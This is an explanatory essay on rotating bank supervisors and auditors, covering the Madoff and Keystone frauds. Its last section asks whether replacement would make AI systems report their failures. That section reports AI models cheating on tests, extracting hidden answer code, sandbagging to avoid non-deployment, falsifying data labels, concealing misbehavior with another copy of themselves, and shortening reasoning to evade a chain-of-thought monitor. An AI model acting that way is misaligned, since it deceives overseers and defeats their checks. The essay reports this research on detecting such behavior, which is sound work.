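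The Conference of State Bank Supervisors objected to the first draft of the research in a March 2012 letter to the economists. CSBS (2012) rejected the premise that a harsher rating must be the correct one. It also argued that federal and state agencies share their conclusions whoever leads the examination, and that examiners from both often take part, so the research doesn't compare two independent judgments. The point about sharing is fair, but sharing probably makes the measured gap too small. If federal and state examiners talk to each other before settling a rating, their ratings should be closer together than they would be otherwise.

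CSBS also complained that the draft offered no evidence for its suggestion that the industry had captured state supervisors. The abstract of the January draft by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) named regulatory capture among the explanations for the differences between states. The abstract of the published article, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), instead attributes the gap to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. The economists found no support for self-interest as an explanation, including the hope of a job in the industry.

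If examiners are lenient because they worry about local unemployment and are understaffed, moving them between banks within a state would do little to make them stricter.

The change to alternating examinations also allowed a comparison with closer supervision, because federal and state examiners had previously both overseen these banks in each period. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues compared the eight quarters on either side of the change with the same period at similar banks whose supervision had not changed. Once the agencies began taking turns, the state-chartered banks got better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. The examiners were more lenient when they took turns than when both oversaw a bank in the same period, so replacing one reviewer with another is a weaker check than adding one.

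### An early federal visit in the 2008 crisis

Leniency should matter most when many banks are in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same schedule to study what happened after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Some banks were due for a federal examination in the following 18 months because a state examiner had led their last one, while others had just had a federal examination. Before the crisis, the two groups were alike in size, capital, profits and ratings.

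The table shows how an early federal examination changed the outcomes at about 3,600 banks up to the end of 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of an early federal examination | Average for all banks in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 3 or worse | 9.5 points more likely | 21 percent |
| Public enforcement action | 5.7 points more likely | 18 percent |
| No dividends paid | 3.2 points more likely | 11 percent |
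| Net income restated downward | 1.3 points more likely | 4.7 percent |
| Bank failed | 3.2 points more likely | 3.4 percent |

Restatements are the most direct evidence that examiners found something. US banks file quarterly accounts with their regulators, and the likelihood that a bank corrects an earlier filing jumps in the month of an examination and just after it. At banks where federal and state examiners alternate, the jump was larger after federal examinations. Banks know in advance when either examiner will come, so the difference probably reflects what the federal examiners did during their visits. Correia and colleagues can't tell whether the banks would eventually have made the corrections without an examination.

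Data on dividends and capital support the same conclusion. Banks with an early federal examination paid their shareholders less, by 1.4 percent of the banks' pre-crisis assets. That should have left them with more capital than other banks, but they reported slightly less. Correia and colleagues conclude that the other banks were overstating the value of their loans. Strict examiners might also have pushed some banks to recognize losses that never came, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because recoveries on the banks that failed were low.

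The extra failures are harder to interpret. Regulators nearly always decide when a US bank closes. Of the 557 commercial banks that have failed since 2000, all but 28 failed on a Friday, the FDIC's preferred day for closing banks. A strict examiner may therefore close a bank because she has found hidden losses, or because she is less willing to tolerate known ones. Correia and colleagues write that some banks stayed open even though they qualified for closure under some supervisors' standards.

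Among banks that failed, those with an early federal examination failed more than a year sooner, and the FDIC lost about 9 percent less of their assets, compared with an average loss of 22 percent. Both estimates come from only 116 failures, and the estimate for the FDIC's loss is only marginally significant. Faster closure explains at most about a third of the saving. Some of the rest may come from strict examiners closing banks that were in better shape to begin with, which would reflect stricter standards rather than the discovery of concealed problems.

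Banks with an early federal examination also had about 0.8 more federal examinations by the end of 2013, because examiners were short of time and concentrated on banks already known to be troubled. The study therefore measures the effect of several years of closer attention set off by the first visit. These banks also cut jobs and branches and made fewer loans of every type, including business loans with lower default rates. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues had found no effect on loan growth over the longer period from 1996 to 2010.

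### Two examiners from the same agency

Rotation rules mostly replace one person with a colleague from the same authority, so differences between colleagues matter more here than differences between agencies. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) examines how colleagues differ, using 13,020 examinations led by 2,272 examiners from 1998 to early 2020. Two of the economists behind the first study, Sumit Agarwal and Amit Seru, worked on this later paper with new co-authors.

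They first predicted each bank's rating from its financial figures, its state and the date. They call the difference between the actual and predicted ratings the examiner's discretion. It includes anything she learned about the bank that the figures don't show, as well as her own habits of judgment. Because lead examiners rotate among the banks in a region, no examiner should consistently get worse banks than her colleagues. If an examiner's ratings are tougher than predicted at one bank after another, the difference probably comes from her rather than the banks.

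Examiners' average toughness varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.135 rating points after correcting for measurement error. That is roughly a quarter of the usual variation in a bank's rating over time. Federal examiners were on average 0.07 points tougher than state examiners, but toughness varied as much within each group as it did among all examiners.

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues then simulated how this affects a healthy bank that would otherwise receive a 2. The bank had a 4.2 percent chance of receiving a 3 or worse purely because of who led the examination. In the actual data, 6.7 percent of banks rated 2 dropped to a 3 at the next examination. The economists conclude that the examiner, rather than any change at the bank, could account for most changes in rating.

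Federal and state examiners occasionally rate a bank separately at the same time, which allows a direct comparison. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025), slides discussing a later version of the paper, reports that they disagreed in 28 percent of these cases. Disagreement may be less common in ordinary examinations. CSBS wrote in 2012 that after a joint examination the agencies issue separate ratings only when they can't agree, and that this is rare, so some of these cases may have been contentious from the start.

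Much of the disagreement comes from how examiners combine the six component ratings. On average they give about half the weight to management, the most subjective component, and they differ in how much weight they give each of the others. Two examiners can therefore agree on all six components and still disagree on the overall rating.

Silicon Valley Bank shows how much the weights matter. According to Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, before it collapsed it received a 3 for management, a 2 for everything else, and a 3 overall. An examiner who cared less about management could have given it an overall 2 on the same facts. (Correia and colleagues give the bank's rating as 2, so it may have held both at different times.) In this case, putting heavy weight on management, a subjective judgment, produced a useful warning.

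When a bank's rating was one point worse only because of who had examined it, its capital ratio was 1.8 percentage points higher a year later and its loan growth about 10 points lower. Examiners typically differ by much less than a full point. For an examiner one standard deviation tougher than average, the same estimates imply a capital ratio about 0.2 points higher and loan growth about 1.3 points lower (a calculation not in the paper). The effects lasted two to three years, by which time a different examiner had usually examined the bank.

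Banks also seemed to prepare for the uncertainty. In states where examiners' ratings had been hard to predict, banks held somewhat more capital and lent less than similar banks elsewhere. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues see this as a drawback of discretion, but Repullo points out that it also makes banks more prudent.

### Discovery or temperament?

Examiners' judgments contain information that the accounts lack. When an examiner rated a bank worse than expected from its accounts, the bank's existing loans tended to deteriorate soon afterward, and its next rating tended to be worse too.

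But tough examiners don't seem to be better than lenient ones at uncovering hidden losses. If they were, banks should have reported more bad loans after their visits, as they did after visits from federal examiners. Reported bad loans did not rise significantly in the quarter after a generally tough examiner's visit, or in the year after a bank got a worse rating only because of who examined it.

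Agarwal, Morais and colleagues ran these checks mainly to confirm that tough examiners weren't assigned worse banks, so treating them as a test of what examiners discover is an inference. They observed each lead examiner in only about six examinations, too few to measure anyone's toughness precisely, so they could have missed a modest difference in what examiners uncover.

The studies suggest that replacing a state examiner with a federal one changes both the bank's rating and its accounts, and that the accounts change at least partly because the federal examiner finds existing problems. Replacing an examiner with a colleague from the same agency also changes the rating, but there is little evidence so far that it changes the accounts. A downgrade soon after a new examiner arrives is therefore weak evidence that the previous examiner hid or overlooked a problem, and a correction to the bank's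 accounts is much better evidence.

Repullo doubts that anyone can separate the two cleanly. What an examiner learns from talking to managers is unreliable, so even an unbiased examiner who uses it well will sometimes depart from the figures in the wrong direction. He also thinks Agarwal, Morais and colleagues went too far in claiming that the examiners who departed most from the figures added only noise, because they based this on a difference in forecasting accuracy that was only marginally significant.

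An algorithm can't yet replace the examiner's judgment. Examiners predicted future trouble better than a simple formula based on the bank's figures. The current version of the paper, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), adds in its abstract that machine-learning models beat the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce the examiners' overall assessments. Correia and colleagues found that ratings predicted failure within a year better than the usual financial measures, but that simple financial measures did better over longer periods.

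Agarwal, Morais and colleagues also found that keeping the weights on the six components within limits would have made the overall ratings more accurate and reduced disagreement. This would be cheaper than rotating staff. It would also make a rating change after a rotation more likely to reflect something the new examiner had seen, but it wouldn't correct a component rating that was wrong.

### Auditors who know the bank well

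The argument for rotation assumes that familiarity makes a reviewer less critical. Bhat, Desai and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea in *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper. They used confidential records naming the partners who led audits of US bank holding companies from 2006 to 2019, and looked at how much money each company set aside for loan losses.

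The companies set aside more the longer the same partner stayed, especially the smaller companies and those with publicly traded shares. At the smaller companies, this continued after the financial crisis. Bhat and colleagues suggest that partners may become more demanding as they learn more about the client. If so, rotation would remove partners when they are most useful.

An upcoming handover could produce the same pattern. An audit partner who knows that a colleague will take over a listed company's accounts may insist on larger reserves as the date approaches. In the Chinese study of audit partners, the benefit likewise came in the outgoing partner's last year. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether reserves rose steadily throughout a partner's tenure or mainly at the end. Larger reserves also aren't necessarily more accurate.

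The identity of the audit partner made only a modest difference, and Bhat and colleagues could detect none in the years after the crisis. Audit partners seem to be more alike than bank examiners, possibly because accounting standards favor losses that an auditor can verify, which leaves less room for personal judgment.

### The missing test of scheduled rotation

None of these studies tests the rules that the ECB and the US agencies apply to the supervisors of large banks. The alternating schedule shows what happens when the reviewer has a different employer, but the same two agencies keep coming back, so neither is new to the bank. The study of individual examiners shows how much examiners differ, but it doesn't compare an examiner in her fifth year at a bank with the person who replaces her. The audit study does measure length of service, but auditors work for a private firm that the bank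 pays.

Another difference is that the five-year limits apply mainly to large banks. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets don't take part in the alternating schedule, and the study of individual examiners leaves out the largest banks because their examiners don't rotate in the regular way. Replacing one person may change the verdict less at a large bank, where most of the team stays, than at a small bank, where the lead examiner decides most things.

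The ECB probably has the records for a better test, because its coordinators rotate. At the ECB's research conference in September 2025, Repullo urged it to start using its supervisory data to study how the composition of Joint Supervisory Teams affects supervision, which suggests it had not yet published such a study. Until someone does this work, the case for rotating individual supervisors rests on studies of loan officers, auditors and competing agencies.

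## What can a new reviewer find when the records are false?

When federal and state examiners disagreed about a bank, they were generally disputing what real loans were worth. Bernard Madoff's investment firm, by contrast, recorded trades that never took place, and the First National Bank of Keystone recorded loans it no longer owned. These two American frauds are useful tests of how much a new reviewer can learn from false records.

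### Five reviews of Bernard Madoff

Madoff ran a well-known stock-trading firm and managed money, much of it for feeder funds, which collect money from investors and pass it to another manager. He claimed to buy shares in large American companies and to limit his losses with options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a set price. In fact he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. He confessed in December 2008, and a judge later sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

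The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992, and its staff had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Kotz (2009), the SEC's inspector general, told the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* that the staff never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

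| Review | What the staff relied on | What happened to the outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1992, an examination and an investigation | Depository records supplied by Madoff | Nobody asked the depository itself |
| 2004, an examination by the Washington office | Madoff's documents and explanations | Staff drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| 2005, an examination by the New York office | Madoff's documents and explanations | Barclays reported no recent transactions, and nobody followed up |
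| 2006, an investigation by enforcement staff | Madoff's testimony and explanations | The industry's regulator reported no options positions, and nobody followed up |

In 1992 the SEC suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that all of the associate's customers' money had gone to Madoff. It made sure those customers got their money back, but it didn't consider that Madoff might have repaid them with other clients' money. The examiners wanted to see the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks the securities that banks and brokers hold, but they got those records from Madoff. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that asking DTC directly would have exposed the fraud, 16 years before it collapsed.

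In 2004 and 2005, teams in Washington and New York examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one team that the other had already asked for the same information. Although neither team had been influenced by the other's conclusions, they made much the same mistakes. Both concentrated on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers' orders, and neither seriously considered that he might not be trading at all.

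Both teams also noticed contradictions in Madoff's answers. He told the New York examiners that he had no advisory clients, then four, and then "closer to 15". The examiners either ignored such contradictions or asked him about them and accepted implausible explanations.

The Washington team came close to getting evidence from a source Madoff did not control. In December 2003 it drafted a letter asking the NASD, then the securities industry's own regulator, for trading data. The staff never sent it, and later said the data would have taken too long to review.

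Madoff had told the New York examiners that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London. In May 2005 their office asked the bank for records of all trading by two feeder funds and by any other account Madoff controlled. Barclays replied that Madoff's firm had recently opened an account but that it showed no recent transactions. It added that a British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. That left room for an innocent explanation, but nobody wrote to the affiliate to check. The assistant director who had sent the request saw no need to follow up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.

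In May 2006, Madoff testified in an SEC investigation that he cleared his trades through DTC, and he gave the staff his account number. According to Insurance Journal (2009), he later said he had believed it was "game over" and was "astonished" when the SEC didn't follow up. The staff asked the NASD whether he held any options on a particular date, but took the matter no further when the NASD found none. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that were supposedly on the other side of his trades, then decided not to send it.

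### What the unsent letter would have shown

For the *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), the SEC's Office of Inspector General hired experts from FTI Consulting to repeat parts of the SEC's work with outside data. They took the account statements of one feeder fund, Kingate, for 10 to 15 March 2005, chose 14 of the 44 stocks that Madoff claimed to have traded for it, and compared his figures with the trades his firm had reported to the NASD. In all 14 stocks, on every trading day, the trades he claimed for this one client exceeded the firm's entire reported volume.

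The experts knew they were looking at a fraud, which made it much easier to choose the right test. But the account statements came from the examiners' own files, so the SEC already had Madoff's side of the comparison and lacked only the records that the draft letter would have requested.

Better reviewers might also have caught Madoff. Both examination teams were relatively inexperienced. Kotz found that many private firms, which had no legal power to demand information, had looked into Madoff and decided that investing with him was unwise. Employees at one firm worked out that the options exchange did not have enough volume for the trades he described, and thought it inconceivable that he could have found anyone to make such large trades privately.

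This is a good argument for skill, but besides reading Madoff's records more cleverly, those employees compared his claims with the volume of options that everyone else was trading, which he could not falsify. The SEC's staff had much of the same analysis and dismissed it.

Rotation would have done little about the reasons for the SEC's failure. Kotz found no evidence that the reviews were influenced by financial or other improper ties to Madoff, or by an SEC official's relationship with Madoff's niece, whom the official later married. The staff avoided outside sources partly because the data would take time to review. They may also have worried about disrupting Madoff's business, and one team believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the feeder funds. A successor in the same office would probably have had the same worries.

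The unsuccessful reviews also helped Madoff, who told hesitant potential investors that the SEC had already examined him. This reassured some of them. Another reviewer who reads the same false records and finds nothing can therefore mislead outsiders further, because they count the second clean result as more evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Half of a bank's assets

The First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, had securitized many of its loans, pooling them and selling investors the right to the payments. The OCC closed the bank on 1 September 1999. The bank's books still included $515 million of loans that it should have removed after selling them, according to the OCC's *FDIC Announces Receivership of First National Bank of Keystone, Keystone, West Virginia* (1999). The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2000) put those loans at nearly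 half of the bank's assets and the expected cost to the deposit insurance fund at more than $700 million. CFO's *Bank Regulator Fines Grant Thornton 300K* (2006) cited a later estimate of $563 million.

Unlike Madoff's invented trades, Keystone's loans had really existed, which probably made the deception harder to detect from the files. The lie concerned who owned the loans, so an examiner who sampled them to check their ratings could have found real borrowers with real debts. Even an expert judgment of their credit would not have tested ownership.

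The OCC's examiners had visited Keystone many times. Bank Director's *The Collapse of Keystone* describes how managers withheld basic documents such as the general ledger, the bank's main record of its accounts. They also answered questions so late that the examiners had no time to review the replies before their next scheduled examination elsewhere. The Treasury's inspector general saw this as a deliberate plan, since examiners "would eventually leave the bank with issues unresolved." Even so, in 1995 the examiners found that a $130 million portfolio of home-improvement loans was out of balance by as much as $12 million, or about 9 percent.

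In Argentina, a fixed handover date put pressure on loan officers who had something to hide. At Keystone, the schedule helped people who were hiding problems, because they only had to hold out until the examiners left. A handover date is useful if the departing reviewer has to pass on her unanswered questions. If those questions are dropped when she leaves, the bank can avoid answering them by waiting.

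Keystone's outside auditor, Grant Thornton, should have provided a second check. In 1999 it told the OCC that the bank's balance sheet was "the most accurate it has been in three years", according to American Banker's *One Year Later, Fallout from Keystone Failure Continues*. When the OCC fined the firm $300,000 in 2006, it alleged that the auditors had ignored "unequivocal, written evidence" that nearly a quarter of the bank's assets could not be accounted for. If that is true, the auditors had the evidence they needed and failed to act on it, much as the SEC failed to act on the replies about Madoff.

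The Treasury's inspector general concluded, in a review covered by American Banker's *Treasury*, that the OCC may have relied too heavily on those audited statements. If the auditor trusted the bank, an examiner who trusts the auditor adds no independent check.

The OCC's examiners uncovered the fraud in August 1999 by contacting companies that the bank did not control. Bank officials had falsified documents to make it look as though these companies were only servicing the $515 million of loans, which means collecting the payments on the bank's behalf. The examiners learned that the bank had already sold about half of its assets. The inspector general thought that the examiners had reason to verify the loans directly earlier, possibly as early as 1997.

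Early in 1998, the FDIC asked to join the OCC's examinations of Keystone, but the OCC at first refused. The FDIC would have brought new people and a strong motive to find problems, since its insurance fund would have to pay if the bank failed. It is impossible to know whether they would have contacted the servicers any sooner.

### What examiners learn beyond the published figures

Frauds on this scale are rare, and they don't show how much examiners normally learn from looking beyond a bank's published figures. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, using confidential Federal Reserve ratings of bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. Their data covered 25,245 examinations of 2,593 companies from 2005 to 2023.

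They first built a model to predict each company's rating, which is on the same scale as CAMELS, using its previous rating, its financial reports and, for publicly traded companies, stock-market data. They rounded the prediction to a whole number and subtracted it from the rating that the examiner actually gave:

Deviation = actual rating − rounded predicted rating

The model explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Beyhaghi and colleagues interpret the rest as reflecting both what the examiner found out and how she judged it. If new information contributes, deviations in either direction should be larger when the examiner has better access to the company. The average size of a deviation was 0.219 grades, and it changed as follows.

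| Circumstance | Change in the average deviation, in rating grades |
|---|---|
| Examiner works off-site instead of at the company | 0.027 smaller |
| Examiner's office is more than 50 miles away, instead of under 25 | 0.033 smaller |
| Examiner is both off-site and more than 50 miles away | about 0.07 smaller |
| Company's shares are publicly traded | 0.042 smaller |

These effects are modest. Since ratings and rounded predictions are both whole numbers, an average of 0.219 means at most 22 examinations in 100 ended in a rating other than the predicted one. Moving the work off-site would remove about three of those 22, and also using a distant examiner would bring the total removed to about seven. (The paper does not include this conversion.) Working off-site made more difference for privately held companies, which had no share prices or stock analysts to supply information the examiner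 might miss.

Distant or off-site examiners might get more predictable companies, so Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at cases where a company's examiner changed. The distance effect persisted, at 0.019 grades, and rose to 0.035 when they allowed for differences between the examiners' offices. The effect of working off-site faded, possibly because companies seldom moved between on-site and off-site examinations. For rotation, this suggests that how much a new examiner adds depends partly on how easily she can learn about the company.

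A rating with a large deviation isn't necessarily accurate, though. An examiner who lives near a bank and has become too friendly with its managers could give it an undeserved 2, which would count as a deviation just as a well-founded 4 would. Other studies of examiner disagreement found that individual examiners are also persistently tough or lenient.

Beyhaghi and colleagues reply that unexpected ratings predict how a company changes afterward. A company rated one grade worse than predicted had about 5.9 percent fewer assets a year later, and its ratio of equity to assets was 0.3 percentage points higher. The results barely changed when they allowed for each examiner's usual toughness. But a company is likely to become more cautious after a bad rating whether or not it deserved one, so this isn't strong evidence that the examiner had discovered anything.

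The results for lenient ratings fit Beyhaghi and colleagues' interpretation less well. When an examiner gave a rating one grade better than predicted, bad loans were later higher by 0.1 percentage points of assets, compared with an average of 1.3 percent. If examiners had been lenient because they had learned something reassuring, bad loans should have been lower. Some examiners probably gave lenient ratings because they missed or excused a problem. Beyhaghi and colleagues themselves suggest that leniency may allow risks to build up.

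### Inspections and automated tools

On-site inspections also reduced risk-taking and lending to weaker firms, according to studies of Italy (Angelini, Passalacqua and others) and Portugal (Bonfim and others) cited by Beyhaghi and colleagues. The Portuguese study is about "zombie" lending, in which a bank keeps financing a failing company, much as some loan officers evergreen bad loans. To detect it, an inspector has to ask whether the borrower could have paid without the new money.

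These studies measure the effect of inspecting a bank but don't compare new inspectors with established ones. Inspecting a bank on site also differs from seeking evidence outside it. An on-site examiner can interview managers, watch staff work and demand records on the spot, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent. But the bank still supplies nearly everything she sees. SEC examiners on Madoff's premises and OCC examiners at Keystone faced this problem.

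Supervisors are also turning to "SupTech", software that searches banks' data for signs of trouble. It can check every loan when an examiner has time for only a sample, and it can apply the same test to every bank. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik examine its use in Brazil in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (2025) and present it as evidence that supervision disciplines banks.

A program's usefulness against false records depends on where its data come from. One that analyzed only Keystone's ledger would have counted the $515 million in loans as the bank's own. A simple comparison with the servicers' lists of who owned each loan could have revealed the gap. The Argentine credit registry made this kind of comparison possible.

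### More reviewers or more evidence

A simple calculation shows the difference between adding a reviewer and adding a source. Suppose that a false set of records has a probability r of containing some trace of the problem, such as an inconsistency that a careful reader could notice. If the trace is there, each reviewer has a probability q of spotting it. The chance that at least one of n independent reviewers finds the problem is then:

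r × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

If r is 0.4 and q is 0.5, one reviewer has a 20 percent chance. Two reviewers have a 30 percent chance, and five have about 39 percent. No number of reviewers can do better than 40 percent, because 60 percent of the time the records contain nothing to find. But if an outside source raises r to 0.9, a single reviewer has a 45 percent chance and does better than any number of colleagues working from the original records. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

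Rotation adds another reviewer, and training raises q, but neither changes r, so rotation works better when the last person misread or hid something that is still visible in the file. The Madoff records contained plenty of traces, so the SEC's main problem was a low q. Its five reviews were also not independent attempts, since they relied on Madoff's word on the same central question. At Keystone, an examiner might have studied the loan files for years without learning who owned the loans.

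Outside evidence can be unreliable if the organization under review chooses the source or delivers the records. In 1992 the SEC chose a good source but let Madoff deliver the records. In 2005 it wrote to a bank that Madoff had named, and an organization that chooses who will vouch for it may choose someone who knows very little. After the collapse, a senior SEC examiner said that people running a Ponzi scheme are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records," Insurance Journal reported. An examiner should therefore choose the outside source herself and have the reply sent straight to her. She should also treat "no transactions" as a finding, since an empty reply from Barclays was the closest the New York office came to discovering the fraud.

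The SEC's inspector general recommended that examiners verify a sample of transactions with independent third parties and have direct access to industry databases, so that they don't have to ask the firm for the data. The SEC's examination office agreed to all 37 of the report's recommendations.

Even a small sample can expose a fraud as large as Keystone's. If half of the loans that a bank lists are not its own, the chance that ten loans picked at random all belong to it is 1 in 1,024. Smaller frauds are much harder to catch this way. If one loan in a hundred is false, an examiner would need to confirm about 300 loans to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. Sending 300 letters to catch a 1 percent error may not be worthwhile, although it would cost little compared with Keystone's failure.

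Outside confirmation also covers only a narrow set of facts. A servicer can confirm who owns a loan, and a depository can confirm that a trade took place, but neither can supply soft information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a borrower's managers.

A new examiner may find it easier to ask outsiders whether a bank's records are true, because she has never vouched for the bank. But the SEC's Washington team drafted a letter that could have exposed Madoff's fraud and never sent it, so a supervisory authority would do better to require such letters at every handover than to rely on newcomers to send them.

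## Would the threat of a successor make an AI system report its own failures?

The loan officers in Argentina reported bad news because a colleague would soon look at the same firms and the bank would go on judging the officers afterward. If a bank used an AI system to monitor borrowers and replaced it every three years, would the system become more candid as its replacement approached? Researchers have measured how often AI systems admit their failures and how often different systems make the same mistakes, but these studies did not replace systems on a schedule, so any answer is an inference from the banking evidence.

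### What an AI system has to lose

Such a system runs on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write and to carry out tasks with other software. Developers shape its behavior partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring program assigns the attempt a reward, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. They usually release the model in a fixed form, so working on a bank's loan files doesn't change it unless they use the results in later training.

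A deployed AI system may have nothing like a career. A bank can't take borrowers away from a model it has already switched off, so the model is like a loan officer who is about to retire.

In the ratchet theories of rotation, a departing employee is candid because they have nothing to lose. An AI system about to be replaced might be candid for the same reason, but training can leave it with a habit of hiding problems. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that a single reward has to cover correctness, helpfulness and style, among other things, and that some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty. A model can learn from this to make unfinished work look finished, and it may keep doing so in a bank, where it has no incentive to stop.

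The bank could threaten to replace the system early for concealing a problem. This could work only if the system's behavior depended on whether it expected to stay in use, and such a system would also have a reason to hide its failures. Scheduled replacement is an even weaker threat because it comes on the same date whatever the system reports.

For an AI system, the closest substitute for a career is the reward in training. A developer could have a second model check the first one's work, and deduct more for a failure that the checker uncovers than for one that the first model reported. Reporting is then the better choice whenever the chance of discovery is greater than the penalty for reporting divided by the penalty for exposure. At the Argentine bank, an officer lost 2.3 to 4.5 times as much from exposure as from reporting, so she had to expect a 22 to 43 percent chance of discovery before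 reporting was the better choice. (Hertzberg and colleagues did not make this calculation, which counts only the firms she lost.) A developer could penalize exposure 20 times as heavily as reporting, which would lower the threshold to 5 percent.

But the same training would also reward any concealment that the checker missed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, raises a related concern about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR credits OpenAI with not training models against what appears there, because that would pressure them to conceal their intentions. The Indian loan officers are a rough parallel, since they took more care over what a successor could look up and apparently less over everything else.

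### Rewarding the admission instead

OpenAI has tried something close to the opposite of a threat. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a second output, called a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving.

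Confession training should avoid most of the problems with paying loan officers for each downgrade, because it rewards accurate reports, including accurate reports that nothing went wrong.

Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. In their example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of faking a solution well enough to fool the scoring program, so faking has the higher expected reward. In its confession, the model can show how it faked the result. If the scorer accepts that account more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than a second deception. The argument assumes that a scorer can confirm a fault more easily than find one. Hertzberg and colleagues' theory also depends on bad news that head office can verify.

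OpenAI trained a model with a scorer that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the scorer became worse at spotting these failures. The same scorer judged the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

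Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model obeyed. If it had disobeyed in a quarter of them, for instance, it would have failed to confess about one violation in six.

OpenAI says nearly all the misses came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Neither an amnesty nor the threat of a successor can bring out such mistakes.

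Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. Training generally made the model more likely to name its misbehavior as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model was told that the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50 percent. In borderline cases the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out what a bank would most want to know, that it had done so to stay below the limit.

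They also warn that a model may answer people's questions honestly but leave out what nobody thought to ask about. Both OpenAI publications describe early work, and the original experiments used little data and computing power.

While a model writes a confession, it still has access to the internal computations behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, which another model reading the same answer would not have. Barak and colleagues have not measured how much this access improves a confession. If it helps, an organization should ask the outgoing system for its confession at the end of each task, because the access may be gone by the time a successor arrives.

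### How often AI systems admit their failures

Current AI systems often fail to report problems unless a developer trains them to. In June 2026, METR published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. METR detected a higher rate of cheating, defined as exploiting flaws in the test or using forbidden methods, than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

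METR also listed "concealing misbehavior" among the model's overt tendencies. OpenAI had shared reports of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI's next flagship did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on several tests that bear on honesty.

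| Behavior tested | How much more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Final message misrepresents the coding work, for example by reporting unfinished steps as complete | about 4 times |
| Final message does not mention that the search tool was unavailable | about 10 times |
| Model falsifies data labels in a simulated research task | about 200 times (36 of 100 runs against 17 of 10,000) |
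| Monitor flags serious misbehavior of any kind in simulated office coding | about 2 times (73 of 54,218 tasks against 34) |

OpenAI chose the coding tasks in the first row to provoke dishonesty, so those rates don't show how often either model misleads people in ordinary use. The last row covers more than dishonesty, but it comes closest to ordinary work because OpenAI reran real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. That row also shows the smallest improvement. The newsletter writer thezvi reports progress at Anthropic too, describing its model in *Claude Opus 4.8* as considerably more honest than the previous version, especially when it works through tasks on its own.

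The data-label test, from the outside evaluator Apollo Research, is the closest of these tests to false record-keeping. Astra rarely falsified labels, but when it had done so and was asked about it afterward, it sometimes repeated false claims to a person or withheld corrections.

Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. At its usual rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels. A bank could easily do the same by telling its system why its records matter and what happens when they are wrong. It is unknown whether the effect would carry over from a simulated research task to loan files.

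These low rates may reflect the testing as well as the model. In Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were little evidence either way about the model's real tendencies. METR had made a similar point in June. It found Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring because they suggested OpenAI could detect worse ones, and it said a later model with far fewer faults might have learned to escape detection.

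OpenAI ran one experiment that resembles warning the incumbent about a reviewer, in which it told Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought. This could lead the model to shorten its reasoning disproportionately, so that it occasionally evaded a monitor that read only its reasoning. The loan officers in Argentina, by contrast, became more informative when they expected someone to check. The comparison is loose, because the monitor read the model's reasoning as it worked and could not take over the job. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that announcing a review makes an AI system more candid.

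### A successor that makes the same mistakes

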